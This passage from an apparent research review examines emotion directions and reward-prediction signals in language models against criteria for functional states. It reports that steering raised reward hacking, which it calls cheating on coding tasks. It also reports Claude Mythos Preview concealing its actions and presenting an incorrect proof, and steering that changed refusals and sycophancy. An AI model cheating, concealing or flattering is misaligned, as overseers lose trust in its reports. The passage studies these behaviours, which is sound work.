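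Some apparent changes in decisions might also come from this effect on words. In *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found directions for valence and arousal in open models and steered the models along them. Changing arousal changed how often the models refused requests or agreed excessively with users. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Sun's team proposed an explanation based on word choice, in which words typical of refusals have low arousal and negative valence, so steering makes them more or less likely. A model could then refuse more often without evaluating the request any differently.

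This explanation fits the reward hacking less well. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model away from "calm", it cheated more and produced outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" also increased cheating, but the model could cheat with no visible emotion in its writing, so the change in behaviour did not require emotional wording.

The vector might still supply the decision to cheat. To find out, a researcher could give the model tasks with and without an honest solution. These invented rates of cheating show the two possibilities:

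| | Honest solution exists | No honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 30% |
| The vector drives cheating | 60% | 90% |
| The vector changes the response to being stuck | 0% | 90% |

The published tasks were all of the second kind, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities. The preference results are similarly limited, because an average rise in Elo scores doesn't show whether the effect depended on the activity.

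### Which state does the signal follow?

Of the criteria, the emotion directions meet state dependence best. The marriage prompts changed only the history, as the fixed-request test requires. That history was about the user, but other examples concern the model's own situation. During a long coding session, the "desperate" direction became more active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and had to be efficient. In another transcript, the direction became more active as the model's solutions kept failing their tests, then less active after a dishonest solution passed.

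That sequence resembles the loop between hunger and eating. Raising the direction through steering increased cheating, and in the transcript, the direction's activity fell after cheating succeeded. But these two halves of the possible loop come from different experiments. Nobody has shown that the network keeps some variable near a set point, or that holding the direction fixed would stop it from doing so.

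The same directions also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. In a dialogue, the model represents the current speaker's emotion with one set of directions and the other speaker's with another, nearly unrelated set, but neither set is specific to the AI assistant. A log of another programmer's failures might therefore activate the "desperate" direction as strongly as a log of the model's own failures.

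In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) questions whether the signal follows an emotion. Peiris discusses Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the "desperate" direction became more active when the model tried to prove something unprovable, then less active once it settled on a trivial approach. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" directions became more active as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that these directions may track situations, such as running out of options or having a clear plan. Because people describe such situations in emotional language, a method that starts from emotion words would find directions related to both emotions and situations.

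The proposed test uses episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which find recurring patterns of activity without starting from a list of emotions, and found patterns related to concealment and avoiding suspicion. If activation along the emotion directions did not change during the same episodes, those directions would fail to capture something important about the model's behaviour.

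This dispute matters little for the fourth criterion, because a signal that tracks "few options left" depends on the system's condition just as well as one that tracks "desperation". McDermott's renaming test would favour the plainer name. But a researcher looking for a set point has to know which variable to push. Fixing the direction might also damage the model's ability to detect failure, and *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* requires any successful intervention to avoid this kind of damage.

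### Learning changes the signal, but does the signal change learning?

Most of the evidence on the fifth criterion concerns how training changes the directions' activity. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that made it an assistant, using the same directions for both. After training, the directions for "brooding" and "gloomy" were more active, and those for "playful" and "enthusiastic" were less active. The changes were similar on neutral and challenging prompts. The team also found emotion directions active during reinforcement learning, including "panicked" when the data for a task seemed contradictory. None of this shows that the activity changed what the model learned.

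*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* comes closer to connecting such directions with reward. The researchers trained several models in an emotionally neutral maze and extracted one vector for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. The punishment vector aligned with negative emotions, and steering with it made models report negative states, refuse requests and backtrack excessively. It did so even in models never trained on the maze. The researchers therefore think that training uses an existing direction that represents how well things are going. But the rewards came from the training program, and the experiment doesn't show that the direction controls how much a model learns.

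An emotion direction, like a prompt or a steering vector, could affect standard training only through the gradient, so it would fail the strict test. It could still affect learning within a context, but nobody has tested this.

### Neurons named after dopamine

A reward prediction error signal seems a better candidate for influencing learning. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found components of the residual stream that they call "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". Unlike entropy neurons, which are part of a feed-forward block, each of these is a single number in the residual stream.

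To find value neurons, the team trained a small network to predict from the residual stream whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The predictions stayed about as accurate with less than 1 percent of the inputs left, and those inputs are the value neurons.

For the dopamine neurons, the team divided each solution into paragraphs, had the model finish it several times from the end of each one, and used the share of correct endings as the chance of success at that point. If a paragraph raised this chance from 0.3 to 0.8, the prediction error was about +0.5. A second small network learned to predict these errors from the residual stream, and a small set of inputs was again enough. The predictions were imprecise. Their rank correlation averaged 0.28 across the layers of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though the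 test included only changes larger than 0.3. In the plotted examples, one neuron's activity peaked at a key step and dipped when the model made a mistake.

The main causal evidence concerns value neurons. Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent of them to zero in the second layer of the Qwen model:

| Test | Normal accuracy | Value neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
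| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing the same number of random components left MATH500 accuracy at 77.0 percent. The contrast with factual recall suggests that the value neurons matter specifically for reasoning. But zero may lie far outside a component's normal range, so the damage doesn't show how ordinary changes in its activity affect the model. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They note that the selected neurons may overlap with components that have unusually large activations, and that training the predicting network on different answers may change which neurons are selected.

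Even a perfect prediction of the error would show only that the residual stream encodes it, meaning that an observer could work it out from the activity. For the model to broadcast the error, many other parts of the model would have to receive it and respond. Researchers could adapt the experiment that stimulated rats' dopamine neurons by raising the activity of a model's dopamine neurons after a useless step and checking whether the model then relied on that step more. Even a positive result would apply only to reasoning within a context.

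In one application, a program used the neurons' activity to choose among versions of a text. It generated four versions of each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted error. This raised average accuracy on MATH500 across three models to 72.3 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for the best alternative method. The experiment doesn't show that the network's own components used the signal in the same way.

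### Do the findings hold in other models?

Anthropic's emotion study covered one model, whose weights are private. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without assistant training. The inputs were 205,200 new stories that Claude wrote following the original study's design.

Hollowell reproduced the main structure. The largest component accounted for 26.7 percent of the variation and correlated at 0.72 with human valence ratings. The second correlated at 0.67 with arousal, but only in later layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. With random sets of 27 emotions, the arousal correlation usually fell sharply, which probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions, found no single component for arousal.

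The replication also shows why the token that activates a direction most strongly can mislead. For 52.6 percent of the vectors, that token in ordinary text was a number, punctuation mark, space or function word. The surrounding passages were usually emotional, so the vectors identified passages better than individual words. Hollowell did no steering, so the replication supports the findings about geometry but not those about effects on behaviour.

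*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence from three other models, which process both images and text. Emotion vectors from written stories changed how a model interpreted photographs of faces, and vectors from images had similar effects. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Adding emotion vectors to one model changed its judgement of emotion in 47 percent of images on average, but of gender in only 2 percent.

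Each model has its own coordinates, so the raw emotion vectors from two different models were nearly unrelated. Xing and colleagues learned to convert between the two sets of coordinates from ordinary photographs, without using the emotion vectors or their labels, and the converted vectors still steered the second model. The researchers also removed the emotion directions from a model's natural activity, which impaired its recognition of emotions much more than removing random directions did. The model therefore uses these directions, but the answer in that task is an emotion, so the directions are supplying the content of the answer.

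Models with similar emotion directions can still behave differently. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) describes two models that largely share an emotion representation but differ in how they comply with requests, and it attributes this difference to the later layers that use the representation.

### The missing experiments

The boundary here is the network and its context, with the training process added for influence on learning.

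| Criterion | Emotion directions | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Present in many layers, but not shown to be one shared signal | Suppress the natural activity, count the heads and blocks that change, and compare with random directions |
| Duration | Yes over several tokens, but no mood shown | After repeated failures, give an unrelated task and measure the effect with and without attention to the failures |
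| Modulation | Mixed: they supply emotional words but also change choices | Vary the strength within its natural range on tasks with and without an honest solution |
| State dependence | Yes for the situation and recent history, but no regulated variable shown | Push the suspected variable both ways, with the direction free and then held fixed |
| Influence on learning | Not tested, and at most indirect in standard training | Suppress the natural activity only while the model learns, then test what it retained |

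The dopamine neurons probably count as state-dependent, because their activity partly follows changes in the model's chance of success. No one has tested how widely they act, how long their effects last, or whether those effects are modulatory, and their activity doesn't multiply any weight update.

The emotion directions do better than a fixed prompt or steering vector on state dependence, because the network sets their activity itself. But they don't yet pass the core of the core-and-grades rule. The largest gap is reach, which researchers could test on an open model such as Gemma, since the experiment requires access only to the model's activations.
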